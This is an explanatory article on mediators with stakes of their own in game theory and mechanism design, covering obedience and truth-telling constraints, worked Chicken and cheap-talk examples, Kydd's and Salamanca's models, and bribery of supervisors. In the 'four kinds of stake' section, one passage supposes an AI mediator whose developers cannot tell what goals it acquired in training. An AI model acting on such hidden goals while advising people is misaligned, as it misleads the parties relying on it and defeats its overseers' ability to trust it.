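# Mediators with interests of their own: bias, capture and detection in mechanism design

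## What a mediator does, and what changes when it has a stake

In game theory and mechanism design (the branch of economics that studies how rules and institutions shape the behaviour of self-interested people), a mediator is a third party that takes private reports from several parties and sends each a recommendation or some information. It cannot force anyone to act. An envoy who shuttles between two governments is a mediator, and so is software that gathers figures from competing firms and suggests a price to each. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) describes how RealPage's program combined nonpublic data from competing American landlords and recommended apartment rents.

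Economists usually assume that a mediator has no stake in the outcome and exactly follows the rule it announces. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has complained that such a mediator is an automaton. Real mediators often have a stake. An envoy's government may have an ally in the dispute, a marketplace may sell its own goods, and the company behind an AI assistant may take money from advertisers. How much harm this does depends on the kind of stake, what the parties know about it, and what they can do if they dislike it.

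### The standard model

In 1974 the mathematician Robert Aumann considered players who each receive a private signal from a common random device before they act. *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots* (Forges and Ray, 2024), a review named after Aumann's paper, describes his construction using a mediator. The mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using known probabilities, and tells each player only their own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if following the advice is best for each player as long as the others follow theirs. In the 1980s Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges extended the idea by having players first tell the mediator what they privately know.

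The mediator first commits to a rule, meaning that it cannot depart from the rule later. Each party then learns its private information and reports to the mediator in confidence. The mediator applies the rule to the reports, possibly with a random draw, and sends each party a private recommendation. Finally, each party acts as it likes.

Parties can spoil this in two ways, by lying in their reports or by ignoring the advice. The truth-telling constraint is the condition that no party gains by lying, and the obedience constraint is the condition that no party gains by ignoring its recommendation. Koessler and Skreta (2026), in *Informed communication equilibrium*, put the two into a single inequality. In slightly simplified notation, let $\theta_i$ stand for what party $i$ privately knows, $\theta_{-i}$ for what the others know, and $\mu(a\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the rule recommends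 the combination of actions $a$ after the reports $\theta$. Party $i$'s payoff is $u_i$. Then for every party, every possible lie $\theta_i'$ and every way $\delta_i$ of replacing the recommended action by another,

$$\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\,u_i(a,\theta)\;\ge\;\sum_{\theta_{-i}} p(\theta_{-i}\mid\theta_i)\sum_a \mu(a\mid\theta_i',\theta_{-i})\,u_i\big((\delta_i(a_i),a_{-i}),\theta\big).$$

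The left side is a party's payoff from honesty and obedience, and the right side is its payoff from deviating. If $\delta_i$ leaves the advice unchanged, the inequality is the truth-telling constraint. If $\theta_i'=\theta_i$, it is the obedience constraint. The inequality also covers a party that lies and then disobeys, which Dai and Merotto call a "double deviation". A rule can deter each simple deviation and still fail to deter the combination. A rule that satisfies the inequality for every deviation is a communication equilibrium. Myerson (1986), in *Multistage Games with Communication*, similarly defines it as one in which no player expects to gain by manipulating reports or actions.

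Truth-telling is the less obvious of the two constraints, and Myerson (2007) illustrates it in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. A seller has an object worth either \$0 or \$80 to him, and a buyer values it at either \$100 or \$20. Each case is equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator who asks for both values and splits the difference looks fair, but gives a seller with value \$0 a reason to lie. If he admits his value, he sells at \$10 or \$50, for an average profit of \$30. If he claims \$80, he sells only half the time, but at \$90, for an average profit of \$45.

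When exactly one side is eager, Myerson's fix is to block trade one time in six and otherwise set the price at \$20 or \$80, so that the reluctant side just breaks even. An eager seller then expects \$33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth. Overall, one time in twelve, a sale that would have helped both sides falls through. The plan also depends on secrecy. If the eager seller learned that the buyer was eager before making his own report, he would expect about \$67 from lying and \$50 from telling the truth.

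Such a mediator matters, even if most institutions lack one, because of the revelation principle, which Myerson and several others proved independently: whatever rational parties can achieve in equilibrium under any institution, a trustworthy mediator could achieve with everyone honest and obedient. In the proof, the mediator takes honest reports, works out how each party would have lied and disobeyed under the original institution, and recommends the result. Nobody then has a reason to lie or disobey, because the recommendations already reflect the lies and disobedience each party would have chosen.

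The principle does not guarantee that a mediator can achieve much. Dai and Merotto show that when firms compete on price and each privately knows its own costs, no rule can both elicit honest reports and use them, whatever the distribution of costs. When the firms privately know their demand instead, mediation can work, provided the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. These limits apply even to a perfectly neutral mediator. All of this assumes, as *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) spells out, that the players believe the mediator never deviates from its protocol.

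### An open bias in the game of Chicken

Two drivers head for each other, and each can yield or dare. The payoffs, with row's first, are these.

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row dares** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Neither driver has private information, so the truth-telling constraint does not apply and only the obedience constraint remains. Without a mediator, the game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither driver gains by deviating alone. In two of them, one driver dares and the other yields. In the third, the mixed equilibrium, each driver yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

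A mediator now draws "both yield" with probability $a$, "row dares, column yields" with probability $b$, "row yields, column dares" with probability $c$, and "both dare" with probability $d$. If row hears "yield", column has heard "yield" or "dare" with relative weights $a$ and $c$. Obeying is worth $6a+2c$ and daring is worth $7a$, so row obeys if $2c\ge a$. If row hears "dare", obeying is worth $7b$ and yielding is worth $6b+2d$, so row obeys if $b\ge 2d$. The same reasoning for column gives $2b\ge a$ and $c\ge 2d$. These four inequalities make up the obedience constraint. Since "both dare" gives neither player anything and raising $d$ only tightens the inequalities, any sensible mediator sets $d=0$.

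A neutral mediator who wants the largest total payoff would recommend "both yield" as often as possible, because its total payoff is 12, against 9 for a one-sided outcome. But its probability $a$ can be at most twice the probability of either one-sided outcome, $b$ or $c$, so it cannot exceed 1/2. The best rule is therefore both yield with probability 1/2 and each one-sided outcome with probability 1/4, which gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25. (Forges and Ray's general formula for Chicken games gives the same 1/4.) A driver who hears "yield" under this rule thinks the other will dare with probability 1/3, which makes the driver indifferent between obeying and daring.

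Suppose instead that the mediator openly favours row. It announces that it will always pick "row dares, column yields". Column knows that row will dare, so it obeys, because yielding gives it 2 and a crash gives it 0. Row gets 7 and column gets 2. The mediator has deceived nobody, and the rule is a correlated equilibrium.

Column's only possible protection is to refuse the mediator altogether. If column expects the mixed equilibrium after a refusal, its outside option is worth 4.67, and the mediator must raise column's payoff from 2 to 4.67 while lowering row's as little as possible. Shifting probability from "row dares" to "both yield" lowers row's payoff by 1 for every 4 that column gains. Shifting it to "column dares" lowers row's payoff by 5 for every 5 that column gains. The mediator would prefer to use only the first shift, but then row would hear "yield" only when column was also yielding,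 and would dare instead. For row to obey, the mediator must shift one unit of probability to "column dares" for every two it shifts to "both yield". Together, these three units lower row's payoff by 7 and raise column's by 13. Column needs 8/3 more, so the mediator shifts 8/39 to "column dares" and 16/39 to "both yield", which gives the rule in the third line of the table.

| Rule | Both yield | Row dares, column yields | Row yields, column dares | Row gets | Column gets |
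|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5.25 | 5.25 |
| Favours row, column cannot refuse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Favours row, column can refuse | 16/39 | 15/39 | 8/39 | 5.56 | 4.67 |
| Favours row, column can refuse, mediator can enforce its advice | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 6.33 | 4.67 |

The last line is for comparison, since a mediator by definition cannot enforce anything. The obedience constraint lowers row's payoff from 6.33 to 5.56, and the mediator cannot do more for row because row itself would be tempted to dare.

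How far a mediator can favor row depends mostly on what column gets by refusing. If refusing is worth $v$ to column, row's best payoff is $7-\tfrac{7}{13}(v-2)$ for any $v$ from 2 up to 5.25. When $v$ is 5.25, a mediator serving only row would choose the neutral rule, so nobody could tell from the rule which side it was on. When $v$ is 2, column gets 2, which it could have guaranteed itself by yielding whatever row did.

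The outcome therefore depends largely on what column expects after refusing, and theory does not settle that. Koessler and Skreta study an interested party that chooses the communication device, when the other players cannot communicate outside it and can at most ignore its messages. If nobody has private information, the interested party can obtain any correlated equilibrium that gives it at least its worst Nash payoff. In Chicken, row's worst Nash payoff is 2, so this condition rules out no correlated equilibrium, and the 7, 2 rule remains possible. Column does better only if refusing would leave it with more than 2.

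People behave roughly as the obedience constraint predicts. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich that Forges and Ray describe, subjects followed about 75% of recommendations from rules that satisfied the constraint and 53% from rules that violated it. With two actions to choose from, 53% is close to what one would expect if subjects ignored the advice. Another experiment in their survey, by Anbarci and colleagues, used related games and found that subjects followed recommendations less as the two players' payoffs became more unequal. The mediator was even-handed and the inequality lay in the game, so this result only hints that people may stop following a lopsided rule somewhat sooner than the constraint predicts.

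### Cheap talk and persuasion

Cheap talk, one of two related models that recur in arguments about biased mediators, consists of messages that are free to send, unverifiable and non-binding. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) find that a well-informed sender whose interests differ from those of the receiver, who must act, reports only a coarse range in which the truth lies. Suppose the truth is a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose that number, the sender wants the receiver to choose a number 0.1 higher, and each one's loss grows with the square of the distance from their preferred choice. The most the sender can credibly convey is whether the true number is above or below 0.3. Any finer report would tempt the sender to exaggerate, and the receiver, knowing this, would not believe it.

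In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits in advance to a rule for what the receiver will learn. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and must report the result honestly. The judge starts out thinking that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The investigation that yields the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60. Half of the convicted are guilty and none of the acquitted are, as Rosenthal (2025) notes in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, so the judge has no reason to decide differently. An information designer is a party that, like the prosecutor, commits to such a rule in order to influence what others do.

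Mediation sits between cheap talk and communication through a platform that can verify the truth. *The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) compares all three when the platform is on the seller's side. Suppose a seller knows whether a laptop suits two of three potential buyers or only the third, and the chance that it suits only the third is one in six. The price is a third of what the laptop is worth to a buyer it suits. Under the paper's conditions, the seller then makes 2 sales on average with cheap talk. A platform that commits to a rule but must take the seller's word raises the average to 2.25, and being able to check the truth as well raises it to 2.5.

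The platform earns that first quarter by sending some messages that leave enough doubt for all three buyers to purchase. To keep the seller honest, it must occasionally announce that the laptop suits only the lone buyer, and the seller then sells one. The seller's expected sales are 2.25 whichever report it makes, so it has no reason to lie. Even a mediator wholly devoted to one side must sometimes send messages that hurt that side, or nobody would learn anything from its other messages.

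Parties can sometimes replace the mediator by talking among themselves. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* proves that four or more parties can always do so if each acts alone and messages arrive on time, but two cannot always do so. The drivers in Chicken could openly toss a coin to choose between the one-sided outcomes, but this gives each an expected payoff of only 4.5. To get 5.25 each, they need a mediator who keeps each driver's instruction secret from the other. That secrecy would also hide a mediator's departure from the announced rule.

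### Four kinds of stake

Debates about biased mediators often run together four situations that call for different remedies.

A biased mediator may commit to a public rule, as in the case worked out above. This is the mildest case, because the parties know the odds and can obey, disobey or leave accordingly. The mathematics hardly changes when the mediator has a stake. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) gives the mediator an arbitrary payoff function, such as total welfare or row's payoff, and shows that the mediator's best communication equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game.

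A biased mediator may be unable to commit, in which case its announcement is itself cheap talk and the parties have to consider what it will want to do once it has their reports. Even a partial loss of commitment matters. Koessler and Skreta describe a promoter of a new technology who privately knows which of two situations holds. Before learning which, the promoter would choose a device worth 0.75 on average, against 0.25 for saying nothing. After learning it, the promoter will not always stick to that device, because in one of the two situations it does better by saying nothing, whatever the audience infers from silence.

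A mediator can also be captured, meaning that a party has paid for or otherwise influenced its conduct. Its bias then depends on how much each party offers. In a game of Chicken with a public rule and a column driver who can refuse, moving the mediator from the neutral rule to the row-favouring one raises the row driver's payoff by 0.31 and lowers the column driver's by 0.58, so column would outbid row to keep the mediator neutral. Row can therefore capture the mediator only if something prevents a counter-offer. For example, column may not know about the payment, or may represent thousands of scattered customers who cannot organise one.

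Finally, it may be that nobody knows what the mediator wants. The mediator could be a foreign envoy with obscure instructions, or an AI system whose developers cannot fully determine what goals it acquired in training. Suppose column is sure that the mediator will fully back one driver, but thinks either driver is equally likely. Column then expects 4.5 from obeying, which is less than the 4.67 from refusing. Row reasons the same way, so each refuses a mediator that may be on their side. This calculation assumes that column can assign a sensible probability to each case. Without one, column cannot tell whether obeying is wise or what it would give up by refusing.

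These cases suggest four views about when a mediator with a stake is acceptable. The first is that bias can be harmless, since a mediator with a known leaning may inform and coordinate the parties as well as a neutral one, and sometimes better. The second is that a mediator that depends on one side's money will slant its advice toward that side, and the other side's suspicion will not fully correct for it. The third is that rivalry helps, because people who can consult several mediators with different interests can play them off against one another. The fourth is that rules can bind a mediator, so its motives matter little as long as it cannot profit from breaking its announced rule in a way that nobody would detect.

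## The case that a biased mediator can serve as well as a neutral one

Diplomats often assume that a mediator should be neutral. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, assumed this in 1982 when he tried to persuade Argentina's military rulers to leave the Falkland Islands, which they had just seized from Britain. He sent an envoy to warn their leader, General Galtieri, that the British would fight. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight," but they did.

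In 1999 the Russian envoy Victor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia over Kosovo. The Russians told Slobodan Milosevic, Serbia's leader, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argues that this warning worked and Haig's did not because the mediators favoured different sides. Haig sympathised with Britain and would have issued the same warning even if Britain had been bluffing. Russia sympathised with Serbia and would gladly have told Milosevic if NATO had been bluffing, so its warning was credible. Kydd also cites a rival account in which Russia no longer backed Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little. He further argues that a mediator who favours neither side has the same credibility problem as Haig.

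### Why nobody believes a mediator who only wants peace

In Kydd's model, two sides, the listener and the opponent, divide something worth 1 in total. The listener currently holds 0.6 of it and proposes a new division, which the opponent accepts or fights. In a war the listener wins everything with probability 0.4 and bears a cost of 0.3, so war is worth 0.1 to it. The opponent wins with probability 0.6 and bears a cost that only it knows. The listener thinks this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4. (In Kydd's notation, $s=0.6$, $p=0.4$ and $k=0.4$.) An opponent whose cost is below 0.2 would rather fight than live with the present division. We call such an opponent resolved and any other weak, and the two types are equally likely at the outset.

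If the listener knew the opponent's cost, it would concede just enough to prevent a war, and nothing to a weak opponent. Since it doesn't know, it gambles. Suppose it proposes to keep $0.4+d$. Opponents whose cost is below $d$ then fight. If $f$ is the probability density that the listener assigns to costs in the resolved range, the chance of war is $fd$ and the listener's expected payoff is

$$0.4+d-fd^2-0.3fd,$$

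which is largest at $d=\tfrac12(1/f-0.3)$. Without further information $f$ is 2.5, so $d$ is 0.05. The listener offers the opponent 0.55, and the chance of war is 12.5%.

Now a mediator receives a signal about the opponent, perhaps from its own intelligence service. The signal is either "weak" or "resolved", and it is wrong 40% of the time. A "weak" signal raises the probability that the opponent is weak from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers $f$ to 2. A "resolved" signal lowers the probability to 0.4 and raises $f$ to 3. The mediator tells the listener which signal it received, truthfully or not. If the listener believes the mediator, the results are as follows.

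| Mediator's message | Listener offers | Chance of war if the signal was "weak" | Chance of war if the signal was "resolved" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | 0.50 | 20% | 30% |
| "Resolved" | 0.58 | 3.3% | 5% |

The message "resolved" makes war much less likely whatever the signal was, so a mediator who cares only about preventing war will always send it. The listener can work this out, so it ignores the warning and offers 0.55 as before. A mediator who was indifferent between war and peace would have no reason to lie, but no particular reason to tell the truth either.

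Suppose instead that the mediator also cares who gets what. Its payoff from a deal is $\beta$ times the listener's share, and war reduces its payoff by 0.3. The mediator is neutral if $\beta=0$ and has exactly the listener's interests if $\beta=1$. After a "weak" signal, honesty leads to a smaller concession and a higher risk of war. Relative to a concession large enough to rule out war, honesty is worth $0.08\beta-0.06$ to the mediator and lying is worth about $0.016\beta-0.01$. Honesty is better for the mediator only if $\beta$ is at least 0.78.

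After a "resolved" signal, a mediator who cares too much about the listener's share will hide the bad news to prevent a concession that the listener would want to make. Kydd calls such a mediator "more royalist than the king". With these numbers, the mediator is honest then only if $\beta$ is at most 1.38, so the listener can trust a mediator whose bias lies between 0.78 and 1.38. A mediator with a mild bias of 0.5 is no more credible than a neutral one, and one that leans toward the opponent is never credible.

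This argument is strong on credibility but weaker on peace. In the example above, mediation doesn't reduce the chance of war, although Kydd says the model shows that it makes conflict less likely. The two signals are equally likely, so with an honest mediator the overall chance of war is the average of 20% and 5%, or 12.5%, the same as with no mediator. The listener gets slightly better terms on average and the opponent slightly worse ones.

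Honest mediation reduces the risk of war when the listener starts out overconfident. Suppose the opponent's cost can be as high as 0.7, so that 71% of opponents are weak. An uninformed listener then concedes nothing, and the chance of war is 28.6%. A credible mediator lowers it to 21.4%, because the listener concedes when it hears a warning. The mediator is credible here if its bias is between 0.47 and 1.38. Argentina in 1982 looks like this kind of listener, which makes it a good case for Kydd, although his main example is not.

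### Bias in place of a promise

Kydd's mediator learns about the opponent from its own sources. In the standard model, mediators have to rely on what the parties tell them, and a different kind of bias is useful.

In the earlier cheap-talk example, an expert knows a number between 0 and 1, the receiver wants to choose exactly that number, and the expert wants the receiver to choose a number that is higher by a gap $b$. The expert could still convey something with a gap of 0.1, but Jain and Roy (2026) explain in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that direct talk conveys nothing once the gap reaches 1/4. The receiver then always chooses 0.5, and its payoff, which is minus the average squared error, is $-1/12$, or about $-0.083$. If the expert instead reports to a neutral mediator committed to the best possible rule, the receiver gets $-b(1-b)/3$ for gaps up to 1/2, a result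 Jain and Roy credit to Goltsman, Hörner, Pavlov and Squintani (2009). For a gap of 0.3, that is $-0.07$.

This neutral mediator has to keep its promise to follow the rule. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) proves that the promise is unnecessary if the mediator has the right preferences. However biased the expert is, some self-interested mediator gives the receiver as high a payoff as the best neutral mediator could.

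An example helps to explain how, using formulas from the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) by Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada. Suppose the expert wants the receiver's choice to be 0.3 higher than is best for the receiver, and the mediator wants it to be 2/15 (about 0.133) lower. In equilibrium they behave as follows.

1. The expert reports "low" if the number is below 0.133 and "high" otherwise.
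2. The mediator always passes on "low". When it hears "high", it says "high" 45 times out of 52 and "low" the other 7 times.
3. The receiver chooses 0.3 after "low" and 0.567 after "high".

Nobody gains by deviating. The numbers behind a "high" report average 0.567, so the mediator would like a choice of 0.433. This is exactly halfway between 0.3 and 0.567, so the mediator is indifferent between the two messages. An expert who sees 0.133 also wants 0.433 and is indifferent, while experts with lower numbers prefer 0.3 and those with higher numbers prefer 0.567. The receiver chooses the average number given the message it hears. Its payoff is exactly $-0.07$, the same as with the best neutral mediator. The expert also does as well as with that mediator, because the receiver is right on average in both cases and the expert's loss is therefore the receiver's loss plus the same constant.

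The mediator's lies make the expert more honest. If the expert talked directly to the receiver and admitted to a number below 0.133, the receiver would choose about 0.067, which is so far from what the expert wants that it would rather exaggerate. Because the mediator sometimes says "low" about higher numbers, the receiver responds to "low" by choosing 0.3, which is close enough to what the expert wants that it is willing to report a low number truthfully.

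A mediator who wanted exactly what the receiver wants would be useless here. It would pass on everything it learned, and the expert would in effect be talking to the receiver directly. The useful mediator leans away from the expert and overshoots the receiver. If its downward bias is $m$, the receiver's payoff in this kind of equilibrium is

$$-\tfrac{1}{12}+(0.2-m)(3m-0.2)$$

for $m$ between 0.067 and 0.2. The gain peaks at 0.133 and vanishes at both ends. At $m=0.1$, three quarters of it remains. So the mediator's bias needn't be perfect, but the range that works is fairly narrow. A mediator who leans the same way as the expert can sometimes help too, according to Mechtenberg and Münster, in *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction*, but only if direct talk would already convey something, which at a gap of 0.3 it doesn't.

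The main paper, *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013), studies chains of self-interested intermediaries. As long as nobody randomises, a chain can never convey more than direct talk, and making any intermediary more biased can only reduce the information that gets through. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference. All of the benefit in the worked case therefore comes from the mediator randomising between two messages in a 45-to-7 ratio, which raises the question of why a mediator who is indifferent between them would use exactly that ratio.

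The appendix offers an answer that assumes the others are slightly unsure of the mediator's bias. The mediator then strictly prefers to say "high" if its bias is on one side of a threshold and "low" if it is on the other. It does not randomise, but to everyone else it appears to, in very nearly the right ratio. A little uncertainty about the mediator's bias is therefore harmless, and even makes the equilibrium more plausible.

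### A mediator bound to a one-sided rule

In *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution* (Salamanca 2023), the mediator still commits to a rule, but chooses the one that gives its favoured party the highest average payoff, subject to the truth-telling and obedience constraints. An expert knows which of two situations holds, and a receiver must choose a number. The expert and the receiver want different numbers in each situation, and each one's loss again grows with the square of the distance between the chosen number and the one they want.

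In one of Salamanca's examples, the expert wants 0 and the receiver wants 1 in situation 1. In situation 2, which has a probability of 10%, the expert wants 2 and the receiver wants 11. The expert has reason to lie in situation 2 because it much prefers a choice of 1 to a choice of 11. The mediator removes that reason by recommending 3 in situation 2, which is as far from 2 as 1 is. The receiver will accept 3 only if it is unsure which situation holds, so the mediator must also sometimes recommend 3 in situation 1, and otherwise recommend 1 there.

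The conflict is milder if the receiver wants 4 instead of 11 in situation 2. The mediator again recommends 1 or 3, but with different probabilities. The average payoffs are as follows.

| | Mild conflict (receiver wants 1 or 4) | Severe conflict (receiver wants 1 or 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver, no mediation | −0.81 | −9 |
| Receiver, with the rule | −0.30 | −8 |
| Expert, no mediation | −1.57 | −3.6 |
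| Expert, with the rule | −1.40 | −4.2 |

In the mild case, the rule helps both the expert and the receiver and is the best rule for each, so a mediator working for either would use it. In the severe case, the rule still helps the receiver but hurts the expert, so a mediator working for the expert would say nothing.

Salamanca proves that this pattern is general. He measures the severity of the conflict by dividing the change in the receiver's preferred choice between the two situations by the change in the expert's. This ratio is 1.5 in the mild case and 5 in the severe one. The direction of the mediator's bias makes no difference when the ratio is below 2, but above 2 only a mediator biased toward the receiver gets any information across. These results hold only if the situation in which the expert wants to lie is unlikely enough. If its probability were above 2/3 in the mild case, or 1/5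 in the severe one, no mediator could help. The last threshold comes from Mitusch and Strausz (2005), who introduced the model and solved it for a mediator who serves the receiver.

In the mild case, an expert in either situation would accept a mediator who works for the receiver. Mediation raises the expert's payoff from −1.69 to −1.44 in situation 1 but lowers it from −0.49 to −1 in situation 2. The expert still accepts in situation 2 because refusing only then would reveal the situation to the receiver, who would choose 4, leaving the expert with −4.

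When the conflict is severe, mediation makes the expert worse off in both situations. The expert can then refuse mediation and explain that it would have refused whatever it knew. Salamanca argues that the receiver should believe this, because it is true and an expert in either situation would want to say it. On this account, the expert refuses because the conflict is too severe for mediation to help it, not because the mediator is biased. But the argument depends on what the receiver would infer from a refusal, and other equilibria exist.

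The expert's position is weaker still if it picks the mediator after learning the situation, because asking for a mediator who reveals nothing would itself give away information. Salamanca (2026), in *Mediation Design by an Informed Party*, finds cases in which an expert choosing in advance would want such a mediator, but an expert who already knows the situation can reasonably choose only one who reveals part of the truth.

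A mediator who gives both parties' interests equal weight can still choose a rule that looks one-sided. In the severe case above, the rule raises the receiver's payoff by 1 and lowers the expert's by 0.6, so a mediator who adds up the two payoffs adopts the receiver's favourite rule. In Kamranzadeh and Zheng's model (*A Neutral Mediator's Favoritism between Symmetric Potential Adversaries*, 2018), a benevolent mediator should propose a lopsided split even between two adversaries who look identical. Someone who saw only the proposal would probably call the mediator biased. The favoured side always accepts, while the other accepts only if it is weak. A refusal therefore suggests that the other side is strong, which makes the fight that follows less wasteful.

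*Biased Mediation*, a paper on how parties select a mediator, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, the parties accept a biased mediator as long as the bias is not too strong. The mediator gives its favourite a larger share and compensates the other side with a better chance of a peaceful settlement. Once accepted, such a mediator can be as good at preventing conflict as an unbiased one.

### Where the models disagree

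Kydd and Salamanca both defend biased mediators, but on almost opposite grounds. Kydd's mediator cannot commit, so its preferences have to make it honest, and a neutral mediator fails. Salamanca's mediator follows a fixed rule and has no preferences of its own to act on, so the parties can trust it whichever side the rule favours. In this model, a neutral mediator could follow any rule that a biased one could.

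Kydd doubts that states can commit in this way. To keep the parties honest, a committed mediator must sometimes let a conflict happen after learning enough to prevent it, just as Myerson's mediator blocks one beneficial sale in twelve. A mediator who hates war would be tempted to break the rule at that moment. Salamanca doubts that Kydd's mediator would know anything. A third party has no obvious reason to understand a disputant better than the other side does, unless it has talked to that disputant. Haig presumably learned from Margaret Thatcher's government that Britain would fight. But if the mediator's knowledge comes from the opponent, the opponent will always claim to be resolved, as Kydd points out, so the mediator will have no useful information to pass on.

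Both criticisms seem partly right, and they limit each argument to certain cases. Kydd's argument applies to mediators who have good independent information and can't commit, such as a great power with spies. Salamanca's applies to mediators who depend on the parties' reports and can commit. Ivanov's result covers mediators who depend on reports and can't commit, but only if their bias matches the expert's quite closely.

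In a model by Rauchhaus (2006) that closely resembles Kydd's, biased and impartial mediators are both effective, but impartial ones do better. According to Salamanca, Kydd later attributed the difference to definitions. Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care how the parties divide the stakes, whereas Rauchhaus's impartial mediator prefers an outcome between the two parties' favourites. It would dislike an excessive concession by either side, which may give it a reason to be honest that Kydd's mediator lacks. If so, the two results are compatible, and a mediator is credible because it cares about the terms, whether or not it favours one side.

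Smith and Stam (2003) drop the assumption that the parties start from shared beliefs. In their model, each side thinks the other is wrong about who would win the next battle, and biased mediators are ineffective. In the economist Wei Li's model, a biased go-between makes the source less truthful too. The mediator's distortions had the opposite effect in the worked case above, where they made the expert more honest, so we cannot assume that an intermediary's bias will make the source more truthful.

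Even the favourable models require the parties to know roughly which way the mediator leans and how far. If Kydd's listener thinks the mediator is equally likely to share its interests or to be the neutral type that always warns, a warning raises the listener's offer by 0.0125, compared with 0.033 if it were sure the mediator shared its interests. The bias must also be the right size, and nothing guarantees that it will be. If one party has bought the bias, for instance, its size depends on the payment and not on what would keep the mediator honest. The bias must also be in the right direction, which is toward the listener in Kydd's model and away from the expert in the worked case. Kydd also sees a practical difficulty in finding a mediator who is on your side but well informed about your opponent. People usually become well informed about a government by spending time with it, which tends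 to make them sympathetic to it. Haig's contact with the British, for example, helped him know them well but also made Argentina distrust him.

### Evidence from conflicts and from the laboratory

Data on real conflicts give the view some support. Salamanca reports that Svensson (2007), a study of civil wars, found that mediators biased toward the government were effective, while those biased toward the rebels had no significant effect. This fits Salamanca's severe case if the government is the receiver and the rebels have private information about their will to fight. It fits Kydd's model equally well if the government is the listener, so the finding doesn't favor either model. Salamanca says it is still an open question whether his conditions explain the finding.

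Gelpi (1999) looked at state leaders who mediated international crises between 1918 and 1988. Challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator. Kydd takes this as support for his model, in which a biased mediator succeeds by getting the side it favors to concede. But he acknowledges that many of these mediators were great powers, who could have paid or threatened their allies instead of informing them. He also cites Regan (2002), who found that conflicts lasted longer when outsiders intervened neutrally than when they took sides, but intervention is a broader category than mediation. These findings are correlations, and outside powers choose which conflicts to enter.

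*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* reports a laboratory experiment in which pairs of subjects negotiated over how to share a resource, each privately knowing how strong they would be in a fight. Some sent messages about their strength directly to each other, and others sent them to a mediator, who then made recommendations. Subjects were significantly more honest with the mediator, as the theory predicts. But mediation did not make peaceful settlements more frequent, even when the mediator was a computer running the best possible mediation program.

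The theory's prediction of more peace applies only to the best equilibrium, and the same game has others. The mediator in this experiment was neutral, so the result is not direct evidence about bias. But it lowers the standard a biased mediator has to meet. By most of the theorems in this section, a well-chosen biased mediator can do as well as the best neutral one, and in this experiment the best neutral one did no better at keeping the peace than letting the two sides talk.

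## The case that a paid mediator will sell its slant

The models in which bias is helpful take the mediator's preferences as given, but a party that can pay the mediator can change those preferences. Economists have mostly studied this problem in mediators such as supervisors, auditors, certifiers and financial advisers.

### The price of silence

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. For example, a factory owner hires an engineer to inspect a sample of a worker's parts and report how many are faulty. If nobody can make secret payments, the owner can simply pay the engineer a fixed salary, which leaves the engineer no reason to lie, and dock the worker's pay for faulty parts.

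Suppose the worker can pay the engineer in secret. Each fault that the engineer overlooks saves the worker money, and the two can share the saving. The engineer therefore reports as few faults as possible. The owner expects this, so she learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire an engineer. The fixed salary that made the engineer neutral also made the engineer cheap to bribe, because hiding faults doesn't reduce it.

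The payment doesn't have to be money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen usually sided with their workers, and that managers could learn very little from them about what went on in the shops.

The owner can respond by paying for bad news. Suppose the supervisor finds evidence that would cost a firm a rent $R$, meaning profit that the firm keeps only because the principal is ignorant. The firm will give up as much as $R$ to keep the supervisor quiet. Some of this is usually lost on the way, since the firm may have to offer an expensive dinner or a job for a nephew in place of cash. If a fraction $k$ of what the firm gives up reaches the supervisor, the supervisor will report the evidence as long as the reward $s$ for doing so satisfies

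$$s\ge kR.$$

If the rent is 10 and half of it is lost in the secret transfer, the reward must be at least 5. The principal then pays 5 to recover 10.

The true cost to the principal may be smaller. If the supervisor finds evidence one time in four, the reward costs 1.25 on average, and the principal could cut the supervisor's basic salary by that much. But most people dislike uncertain pay and want compensation for it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the best contract in Tirole's model as a compromise between deterring bribes and insuring the supervisor.

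The reward must be larger still if the firm can pay the supervisor not to search. Suppose searching takes effort that the supervisor values at 0.5. Before the search, the firm expects to lose 2.5, so it can deliver a bribe worth 1.25 to a supervisor who does not search. A reward of 5 is also worth 1.25 on average, but only 0.75 after subtracting the effort, so the supervisor takes the bribe. To prevent this, the principal must raise the reward to 7. The extra 2 shrinks as searching takes less effort or becomes more likely to succeed. This fits a result in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) that the principal can ignore this kind of bribe if supervision is likely to produce information with little effort.

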